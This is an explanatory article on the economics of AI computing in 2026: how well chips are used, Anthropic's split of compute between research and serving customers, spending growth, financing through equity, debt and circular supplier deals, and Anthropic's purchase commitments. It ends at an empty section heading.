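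This is good evidence that buyers aren't stockpiling chips nobody needs. It is much weaker evidence that the chips are running, because a lack of power would leave chips in storage and cause a shortage of working ones. Rental prices have the same weakness. They should fall if owners have working chips without customers, but chips that aren't plugged in don't add to the rental supply, so prices can stay high while warehouses are full.

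### Installed and well used

Utilization is the share of a chip's available time or computing power that goes to useful work. A company can install every chip it buys and still have low utilization, for instance if it needs enough chips for the busiest hour and demand drops at night. Anthropic schedules training around its peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted by Axios. This also uses some of the chips that would otherwise be idle when demand is low.

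Power use is an unreliable measure of how much work chips are doing. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory can draw full power while delivering a fraction of its potential output, as Gamble notes.

Microsoft's results suggest that it had plenty of room to use its existing chips more efficiently. It increased the throughput of its Copilot workloads by more than 50% in one quarter by optimizing its infrastructure, according to AlphaSense. Efficiency gains also contributed to the growth of Foundry, its service for building AI applications, whose revenue more than tripled in a year. Some of Azure's recent growth therefore came from getting more out of chips that were already running, so we can't work out from cloud revenue how many new ones Microsoft switched on.

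## How do AI developers divide computing between research and serving customers?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and development (R&D) and less than a third on serving customers. R&D compute covers experiments and training. Serving customers takes inference, or running a finished model to produce answers or actions. Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence on this split because OpenAI hasn't filed public accounts, and Google and Meta don't report their AI labs' compute separately.

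### The split in Anthropic's prospectus

Most of Anthropic's spending on what it calls compute and infrastructure went to R&D in the first half of 2026, and less than a third was "estimated to serve Claude customers," according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of the company's operating costs. They cost $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

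R&D World, in a chart linked from Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026), puts total R&D spending for the same six months at $9.74 billion. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs, such as researchers' pay. The two figures overlap because both include R&D compute.

These figures and the operating loss of $693 million allow a rough reconstruction. Adding the loss to revenue gives total operating expenses of $16.98 billion.

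| Expense, first half of 2026 | Amount | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for customers | Under $3.0 billion | Less than a third of $8.945 billion |
| R&D compute | About $6.0 billion or more | The rest of the compute bill |
| Other R&D, such as pay | Under $3.8 billion | $9.74 billion minus R&D compute |
| Everything else | Over $4.2 billion | What remains of $16.98 billion |

The second row assumes that all compute not used for customers went to R&D. Some may have gone to free users or to staff in other departments, so R&D spending on compute could be lower. It would still be above $4.5 billion if it was "most" of the bill.

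Anthropic's $6 billion R&D bill probably covers much more than training its latest model. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to R&D, but that only a minority of that R&D compute went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, smaller test runs and models it never released. The proportions may have changed, but developers still have to try many ideas to find the few worth using at full scale.

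### The third quarter

Anthropic added third-quarter results when it amended the prospectus on 2 November. In the table, revenue and the third-quarter compute expense come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research page. Sacra also gives a second-quarter ratio of revenue to compute expense of 2.08, which implies the compute figures for the first two quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
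| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

These interim figures are unaudited, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, is still a preliminary prospectus.

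In May, Quartz (2026) cited leaked figures from a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had spent 71 cents of each revenue dollar on compute in the first quarter and would spend 56 cents in the second. The table shows that the first-quarter figure was almost exactly right, and that Anthropic spent a smaller share of its revenue on compute in the second quarter than forecast.

Anthropic's compute expense rose 78% in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47%. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to short-term computing contracts and non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on the short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year ones. The donation charges were $2.0 billion,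 and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

Short-term compute therefore made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the premium it paid. If the premium was 50%, that short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, or $1.7 billion less. Much of the rise in spending would then have come from higher prices rather than more computing.

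Some of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus data centers, with a discount while they came online over the next two months. The agreement runs until 2029, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At full price, it costs $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to most of the $4.3 billion rise in Anthropic's compute expense. It is unclear whether Anthropic classes the deal as short-term.

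Cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

The first-half split may not hold for the third quarter. If the cost of serving customers had only kept pace with revenue, it would have been at most $3.1 billion, or 31% of the compute bill. But if Anthropic rented all of the short-term compute because customers were hitting usage limits, serving them accounted for at least half of the bill.

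### How fast spending on compute is growing

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI on 18 November, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, about tripling each year. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of about $39.5 billion.

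The growth rate is easy to check from these two figures. About 3.1 years separate the middle of 2023 from the middle of the third quarter of 2026, so:

yearly growth = (39.5 ÷ 0.433)^(1 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 4.3

Expensive short-term compute has little effect on this result. Removing a 50% premium from the third-quarter figure would lower growth to about 4.0-fold. Sacra's figures for the first nine months of each year also show 4.3-fold growth, from $4.4 billion in 2025 to $18.8 billion in 2026.

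OpenAI's reported cloud spending was $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, 3.1 times as much. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's accounts because the 2026 figure is a plan.

Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025. If its fourth-quarter expense only matches its third-quarter expense, it will spend $28.7 billion in 2026, or 57% of OpenAI's planned total.

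Revenue has grown even faster than compute spending at Anthropic, but not at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, so its compute spending fell from $1.72 to 57 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Its compute spending is growing about as fast, so that spending is probably not shrinking much relative to revenue.

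These growth rates are in dollars, so they probably understate the growth in computing power. They also combine research with inference, so they can't show which of the two grew faster.

### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned.

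About half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent went to Microsoft, including 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering what customers paid for. OpenAI probably also used Microsoft's servers for research. Its research budget was about $19 billion, which leaves at most $15 billion for cost of revenue, and 81% of that is about $12 billion. Microsoft received about $17 billion in all, so at least $5 billion must have come from other spending, most likely research. The amount could be much higher, because the $15 billion also had to cover sales and administration, leaving less for cost of revenue.

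The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, have more detailed breakdowns. Epoch AI used them to separate research from inference, and made a similar estimate for Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information. The table adds OpenAI and the reconstruction of Anthropic's first half of 2026.

| Developer and period | Revenue ($ million) | R&D compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Main evidence |
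| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | Part of 2,900 for staff and other costs | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,286 | About 6,000 or more | Under 3,000 | – | Prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | Part of 16,300 for all cloud computing | Part of the same 16,300 | – | Leaked accounts and press reports |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 48 | Prospectus |
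| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 72 | Prospectus |

On these estimates, R&D took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, compared with 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. But Anthropic's annualized spending on R&D compute was about 22 times MiniMax's and 11 times Z.ai's.

The developers differ mainly in revenue. Z.ai spent $6.80 on R&D compute for each dollar of revenue, MiniMax spent $2.70 and Anthropic 91 cents. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while inference costs grow with use, so a high research share can mean that a company has few customers. It can also mean that customers run the models on their own servers, in which case the developer pays for training but not inference.

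Anthropic's 2025 total is probably about right. The revenue in its prospectus, $4.585 billion, is close to the $4.5 billion in the table. To reach $6.8 billion in compute spending for the year, it would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. That is plausible, since it averaged $1.5 billion a quarter over the first three quarters and spent $3.4 billion in the quarter after the fourth.

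The split between research and inference is less certain. Epoch AI took the reported gross margin of 40% and assumed that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, went entirely to inference compute. But that 60% is the cost of revenue, which can also include customer support and payment fees, so inference may have cost less.

On these figures, the cost of the compute needed to earn a dollar of revenue fell from 60 cents to less than 18 cents between 2025 and 2026. Better software and fuller use of each chip could explain some of the drop, but a threefold improvement in such a short time is surprising, so the two figures probably don't count the same costs.

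### Deciding what counts as research

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it uses inference to train a model. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take far more computing than adjusting the model. The chips producing them are running a model, just as they would for a customer, but the company is paying for research.

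Suppose a developer uses 70% of its compute for research and 30% for serving customers. If reinforcement learning takes 40% of the research compute, and three-quarters of that goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks, those attempts use 21% of all compute. Generating attempts is inference, as is serving customers, so inference takes 51% of the total. The research share is more useful for judging a company's priorities, and the inference share is more useful for predicting which chips it needs.

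It is also hard to divide the cost of clusters that serve customers by day and train models by night. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips and costs $100 million a month. Customers need 8,000 chips at the busiest hour but only 4,000 on average, and training uses the rest. If the company divides the cost by actual use, it assigns $40 million to serving customers. It could also justify assigning $80 million, because it has to keep 8,000 chips available for them. Anthropic schedules training around its peak hours, so it has to choose some way to divide the cost.

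The company's own use of its models is a third gray area. Buntz reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. When a researcher uses Claude to write training software, the compute is clearly an R&D cost, but the same model might also help an accountant or answer a customer's complaint. The sums may be small for now. If 5,000 employees each used $2,000 of compute a month, the yearly cost would be $120 million. If every employee ran many agents, usage could conceivably reach $50,000 a month each, or $3 billion a year in total.

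How a developer accounts for free users has the clearest effect on gross margin. It can treat the cost of serving them as a cost of revenue, or as marketing, since some of them will later pay. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's $16.3 billion of compute in 2025 consisted of $5 billion for paying customers, $3 billion for free users and $8.3 billion for research, and that compute was its only cost of revenue.

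| Treatment of free users | Gross margin | Apparent research share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of revenue | 39% | 51% |
| Marketing | 62% | 69% |

The estimated research share changes only if an outsider counts all compute outside cost of revenue as research. Outsiders can easily make this mistake when a company publishes its total compute bill and its cost of revenue but doesn't break down the remaining compute spending.

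How a developer records sales through cloud companies can also change its gross margin, even when it's clear what the chips were used for. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $25, and the developer spends $20 on compute. If the developer records the full $100 as revenue and the $25 as a cost, its gross margin is 55%. If it records only the $75 it receives, the margin is 73%, and compute per dollar of revenue rises from 20 cents to 27. Comparisons between developers need to adjust for this, but leaked revenue figures often come without the accounting method.

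### How much a different split would change

Moving a cost from research to serving customers has two simple effects:

fall in gross margin = amount moved ÷ revenue

fall in research share = amount moved ÷ total compute

The next table shows the effect of moving 10% of Anthropic's compute spending from research to serving customers. For 2026, it assumes that serving customers originally accounted for 30% of that spending, in line with "less than a third", and it counts only compute as a cost of revenue.

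| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Total compute | $6.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Amount moved | $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gross margin | Falls from 40% to 25% | Falls from 84% to 78% |
| Research share of compute | Falls from 60% to 50% | Falls from 70% to 60% |

The same change would have cut the 2025 margin by 15 percentage points but the 2026 margin by only about 5, because revenue has grown much faster than compute. The research share is still just as sensitive to this change.

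If all of Anthropic's compute were counted as a cost of serving customers, its margin for the first half of 2026 would be 45%. Sacra warns against reading revenue divided by total compute as a gross margin, because the total includes compute used for research. The 45% figure is still useful because Anthropic has to keep training new models to keep its customers. It is the share of revenue left for staff and everything else after paying for all compute, regardless of how the company divided it between research and serving customers.

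## Who is financing the spending?

Companies pay for AI computing with cash from their existing businesses, equity (money from selling shares), debt, and investments from their suppliers. Hyperscalers use mostly their own cash, AI developers rely on investors, and neoclouds borrow heavily. Suppliers usually invest by buying shares or lending, so the last row of the table overlaps with the equity and debt rows.

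| Source of money | Hyperscalers | AI developers | Neoclouds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own cash | $62.4 billion left after capex (four companies, year to September 2026) | $3.9 billion from operations (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | Usually too little to cover capex |
| Equity | $85.7 billion (SpaceX, June 2026) | $81.3 billion (Anthropic, November 2026) | $1.5 billion (CoreWeave, March 2025) |
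| Debt | Over $305 billion of bonds expected in 2026 | About $35 billion, borrowed by a separate company for chips that Anthropic leases | $8.5 billion chip-backed loan (CoreWeave, March 2026) |
| Suppliers' investments | Minor | $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion later (Amazon in Anthropic, April 2026) | $2 billion (Nvidia in CoreWeave, January 2026) |

The neocloud column lists individual deals rather than totals, so it greatly understates what these companies have raised. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is in the hyperscaler column because the Bank of England classifies it as a hyperscaler.

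Over the past year, the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta covered their combined capex. That total doesn't show whether each company covered its own spending, because Microsoft's surplus isn't available to Amazon.

### Money promised and money received

The table lists the main deals of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX since early 2025, with any conditions attached to the money.

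| Date | Company | Headline amount | Conditions and timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $10 billion first, the rest by the end of 2025, partly dependent on a corporate restructuring |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | Ordinary funding round |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | $15 billion | "Up to" $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Includes part of the Nvidia and Microsoft money |
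| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Committed capital, with $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion subject to conditions |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $25 billion from Amazon | $5 billion at once, the rest tied to milestones |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $40 billion from Google | $10 billion at once, the rest tied to performance targets |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Funding round at a $965 billion valuation |
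| June 2026 | SpaceX | $85.7 billion | Public share sale, paid in cash |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion | Public share sale, paid in cash |

The headline amounts of Anthropic's funding deals from September 2025 to May 2026 add up to $188 billion. However, *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in its entire history when it filed its prospectus in October. The difference is money that Anthropic had not yet received or that was included in two announcements.

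Some investment pledges shrink after they are announced. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built new data centers. When OpenAI raised money the following spring, Nvidia's part was $30 billion.

Public share sales are much easier to interpret, because buyers pay within days. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and the total reached $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so only part of this money will go to AI.

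Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The day before it set the price, the company planned a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78. That many shares would have raised $68.5 billion at $83, so the company must have enlarged the sale by about 155 million shares. Existing shareholders planned to sell 3% of the original total. If they sold no more than that, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees.

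OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to do so in 2027.

Most of the money Anthropic has raised is unspent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which would mean it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. Blake gives a lower figure of $112.4 billion in cash, perhaps because it leaves out short-term investments. Either way, the share sale took the total to around $200 billion. This money is mainly for computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy but hasn't received.

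### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue. Its operations nonetheless brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

The main cause of the loss was Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through notes that convert into 10 million shares, and each share is worth $100. If the share price rises to $300, the notes are worth $3 billion. If the company carries the notes at current value, it then adds $2 billion to its debts and records a $2 billion loss, although it hasn't paid out any money. When the notes convert, the debt disappears and the investor receives shares. The other shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the company.

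| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Revaluation of convertible notes | $72.4 billion |
| Other items | $7.7 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

The "other items" are what remains of the net loss after subtracting the first two rows. They probably include changes in the value of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC passage on the nine-month results that mentions these changes alongside the notes. The nine-month net loss was $104 billion, including $23.3 billion in the third quarter, when the operating loss was only $0.6 billion.

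An accounting charge also made up $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the notes behind the 2026 loss have in effect already converted. If so, this kind of charge should mostly disappear from Anthropic's future results.

Investors in Anthropic have gains on paper. Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023 to 2025, and by April 2026 it valued that stake at $74.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That figure was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, about a quarter of the company's value at the November share sale. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on its stakes in private companies, mostly from Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The gain raised Amazon's profit but didn't bring in any cash to spend on servers.

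Most of Anthropic's net loss reflects a rise in its share price rather than AI spending. Its operating loss and cash flow are much better guides to how much money it needs from investors.

### Bonds

A bond is a loan that many investors can buy and trade. Hyperscalers' bonds are fairly safe for lenders. Google, for example, could repay its bonds with revenue from search advertising even if its AI investments failed.

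Hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to a Bank of England estimate in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The total equals about 40% of the capex that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for the year, but bonds probably pay for a smaller share of it, because the estimate also covers Oracle and SpaceX, and some of the money may replace older debt or be saved for 2027.

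The Bank's wider count of AI debt had reached about $450 billion for the year by 1 October, according to Dina (2026) in *'Not everybody always wins'*. At least about $145 billion must therefore have come from other borrowers, such as chip makers and data-center operators, or from other kinds of debt.

Older forecasts of borrowing are probably too low. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with $1.5 trillion from outside capital. Of that, $800 billion would be private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or bond markets). But if Fitzgerald is right that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will spend a trillion dollars in 2027, those four companies alone will have spent about $2.2 trillion from 2025 through 2027. The total could then stay within $2.9 trillion only if spending fell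 in 2028.

### Loans secured on chips

Lenders usually require collateral from a borrower without a large, profitable business. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, for instance, is secured on chips and on a customer's contract to rent them. Chips are risky collateral because they lose value quickly, and after a default the lender would probably have to sell them when demand was weak.

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up Anthropic's largest chip loan in an unusual way: a separate company borrows about $35 billion, buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes Broadcom's support as covering the chips' residual value, or their worth at the end of the lease.

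Broadcom therefore gets the revenue from selling the chips but keeps much of the risk that they lose value, which its revenue figures don't show. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were resold for little, Broadcom might have to return much of what it earned from the sale.

The financing also makes the purchase hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Augment reports that the parties intended to keep it off the balance sheet. Anthropic's capex wouldn't include the chips either, because another company bought them.

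### Data centers with several owners

Meta is building data centers in Louisiana and Texas through companies in which it owns only 20%. The two projects should cost $41 billion together, according to Fitzgerald. Meta will invest $8.2 billion of that, and its partners and their lenders will provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will then rent the buildings, starting in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

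If Meta had built these data centers alone, its capex would have included the full $41 billion over several years. Under this arrangement, it will include at most $8.2 billion. Fitzgerald isn't sure that even that will count as capex, and it may well not, because companies usually report investments in partly owned businesses separately from equipment purchases. The $32.8 billion excluded from capex is almost as much as Meta's capex for the third quarter of 2026.

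Meta still bears some of the risk. When it announced the Louisiana project in October 2025, it said the first lease would last four years, with options to extend. In return for being able to leave so early, it promised to compensate the owners if it left and the site was worth less than an agreed amount. That promise is a contingent liability, meaning Meta owes the money only if both things happen.

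### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." The Bank's main concern is that banks, funds and technology companies are now connected through so many loans, leases and guarantees that trouble at one is more likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This includes their existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and promises of backup funding. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six companies counted as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

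Much of the $4 trillion consists of orders for equipment and services that the companies expect to use and pay for over many years, so the figure is neither a debt total nor a forecast of losses. Google's purchase commitments and future leases alone came to more than $1 trillion at the end of September. The $4 trillion total is useful because it includes promises like Meta's guarantee in Louisiana, which capex and ordinary debt figures would leave out.

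The Bank found that swings in AI share prices had so far had only a limited effect on other markets and that the UK financial system had been resilient. But lenders have begun to charge weaker AI borrowers more relative to safe ones. This would affect neoclouds first, since they depend on borrowing and have no advertising or software business to help fund their spending. The Bank also expects AI companies to need even more outside money in 2027.

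### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in developers that use their chips or clouds. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by what it calls "strategic business partners" in its prospectus.

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is the most explicit example of a supplier financing its customer. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and in the same agreement Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit line, and the amount Anthropic can borrow rises as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

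Microsoft and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, two of OpenAI's largest investors, were also its customers in 2025. Microsoft paid it $303 million and SoftBank $867 million, together about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

The accounting can make a supplier's results look better than its cash position. When Nvidia buys shares in a developer, it swaps cash for another asset, so the purchase doesn't reduce its profit. When the developer's cloud provider buys Nvidia chips, Nvidia records revenue and profit as usual. This accounting is legal and normal if the shares are worth what Nvidia paid and the customer really wants the chips.

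### Separating outside demand from funded demand

In a hypothetical example, a developer buys $20 billion of computing from one supplier in a year. It receives $14 billion from its customers, $4 billion from outside investors and $10 billion from the supplier. Salaries and other costs take $5 billion, which leaves it with $3 billion.

Nobody can say which dollars paid for the computing. It is possible, though, to calculate how much the developer could have bought without the supplier's money:

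supplier-funded demand = compute purchases − (customer revenue + outside investment − other costs)

| Source of the money | Calculation | Compute it pays for | Share of the supplier's sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's customers | $14 billion − $5 billion | $9 billion | 45% |
| Outside investors | $4 billion | $4 billion | 20% |
| The supplier | $20 billion − $13 billion | $7 billion | 35% |

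The supplier reports $20 billion of revenue, but it would have only $13 billion without its own investment. If outside investors also lost interest, revenue would fall to $9 billion.

Whether this was a good investment depends on how much the developer's customers pay it the following year. If they pay $30 billion and its other costs rise to $6 billion, it can buy $24 billion of computing without investors. If they pay $14 billion again and its other costs are $5 billion, it needs another $11 billion from investors to keep its computing purchases at $20 billion.

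This test gives quite different results for OpenAI and Anthropic, although real accounts are less tidy. OpenAI's revenue covered only 38% of its costs in 2025, so it relied heavily on earlier savings and new investment. Microsoft received about half of what OpenAI spent, but the largest new investor that year was SoftBank, which doesn't sell computing to OpenAI. Much of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI therefore came from outside investors rather than from Microsoft itself. The 2026 funding round was more circular, because Amazon and Nvidia together promised $80 billion of its $122 billion.

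Anthropic's operations produced cash in the first half of 2026, so its customers, rather than its suppliers, paid for all the computing it used. In the first half of 2025, its operations used up $1.5 billion, so it needed money from investors.

### Does circular financing inflate demand?

Critics argue that suppliers are partly buying their own products. Their investments make sales look stronger, and stronger sales raise share prices, which makes it easier to raise money for more investments. If developers' growth slowed, the cycle would reverse. Amazon, for example, would lose cloud revenue from Anthropic while its stake in the company lost value.

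A supplier's investment can also support far more spending than the amount invested, because lenders are more willing to finance a neocloud that Nvidia partly owns, or chips that Broadcom guarantees. The formula above counts that borrowed money as outside investment, although the lenders might not have provided it without the supplier's help. The formula therefore gives a minimum for supplier-funded demand.

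Suppliers can reply that they are financing customers whose sales are real and growing. Anthropic's revenue has grown about 13-fold in a year, and investors that don't sell chips supplied much of its funding. Nvidia's investments are also small compared with its sales. It is investing $30 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If both companies spent all of that on Nvidia chips in the six months to October 2026, it would make up at most 19% of Nvidia's revenue for the period.

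The reply is convincing for Anthropic's current spending but not yet for its future spending. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so revenue has to keep growing quickly for customers to pay for all of it.

There is also some doubt about how much of developers' revenue comes from outside demand. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, though most of the buyers there are presumably ordinary businesses. Some of Anthropic's customers are startups that pay for Claude with investors' money, and they could stop buying if that funding ended.

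Developers' operating cash flow is the best figure for telling the two cases apart. If it keeps up with their compute bills as contracted capacity arrives, suppliers have merely helped customers grow sooner. If purchases rise only when suppliers put in more money, the critics are right. Suppliers can also fund customers by letting them pay later, so unpaid bills are another sign. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose sharply in the quarter to July 2026, though its revenue was also growing quickly.

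Suppliers could settle much of the argument by publishing the share of revenue that comes from companies they have invested in, lent to or guaranteed. Even these companies' names can be hard to find. Broadcom's filing on the $29 billion guarantee refers only to "a customer," and Cape Fear Advisors had to identify Anthropic from Broadcom's press release.

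## What do purchase commitments say about where computing will go next?

A purchase commitment can show where a company plans to get its computing years before the spending appears in anyone's capex or expenses. Anthropic's commitments are the best documented. By November 2026 it had signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing, but about a quarter of that is in contracts that can be ended early or that depend on conditions suppliers have yet to meet.

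### Degrees of firmness

Suppose a developer plans to rent $2 billion of computing a year for five years, then finds after one year that it needs no more. Its total bill depends on the contract it signed.

| Type of commitment | What the buyer owes | Total bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cancelable, take-or-pay contract | The minimum payment, even for capacity it doesn't use | $10 billion |
| Non-cancelable contract with no minimum | Payment for what it uses, at agreed prices | $2 billion |
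| Cancelable order with 90 days' notice | Payment until the notice runs out | $2.5 billion |
| One-year contract with an option on four more | One year's payment | $2 billion |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing until the parties sign a full contract | Usually nothing |
| Announcement | Nothing | Nothing |

Even a take-or-pay contract fixes only what the buyer owes. The supplier may still deliver late, and some contracts lapse if the supplier can't find a site or a lender.

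### Anthropic's contracts by supplier

Anthropic's largest contracts have very different exit terms. The cloud minimums below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which summarizes the amended prospectus. The SpaceXAI terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The Broadcom total comes from Parekh, and the Nscale and Lambda total comes from his account of an earlier draft.

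| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | – |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
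| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | – | Parts lapse if certain conditions aren't met |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Some widely quoted amounts are out of date. The draft listed $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. The first public filing raised these to $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion, and a week later Google's minimum had risen to $121.3 billion.

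If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The three cloud minimums together average about $34 billion a year, according to Sean.

The Broadcom leases are for Google's TPUs. Together with the Google Cloud minimum, they make up nearly a third of the $900.9 billion, so a large part of Anthropic's future computing will probably run on Google's chips. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of requiring cash payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

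It is harder to tell from other contracts which chips Anthropic will use. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases data centers early and chooses most of the chips later. Some of its power and data-center agreements last 20 years, compared with five years for the Broadcom equipment, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). These agreements include take-or-pay terms and require Anthropic to cover fuel costs without a cap. It could therefore still be paying for a gas plant after replacing the chips several times.

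### Why the reported totals differ

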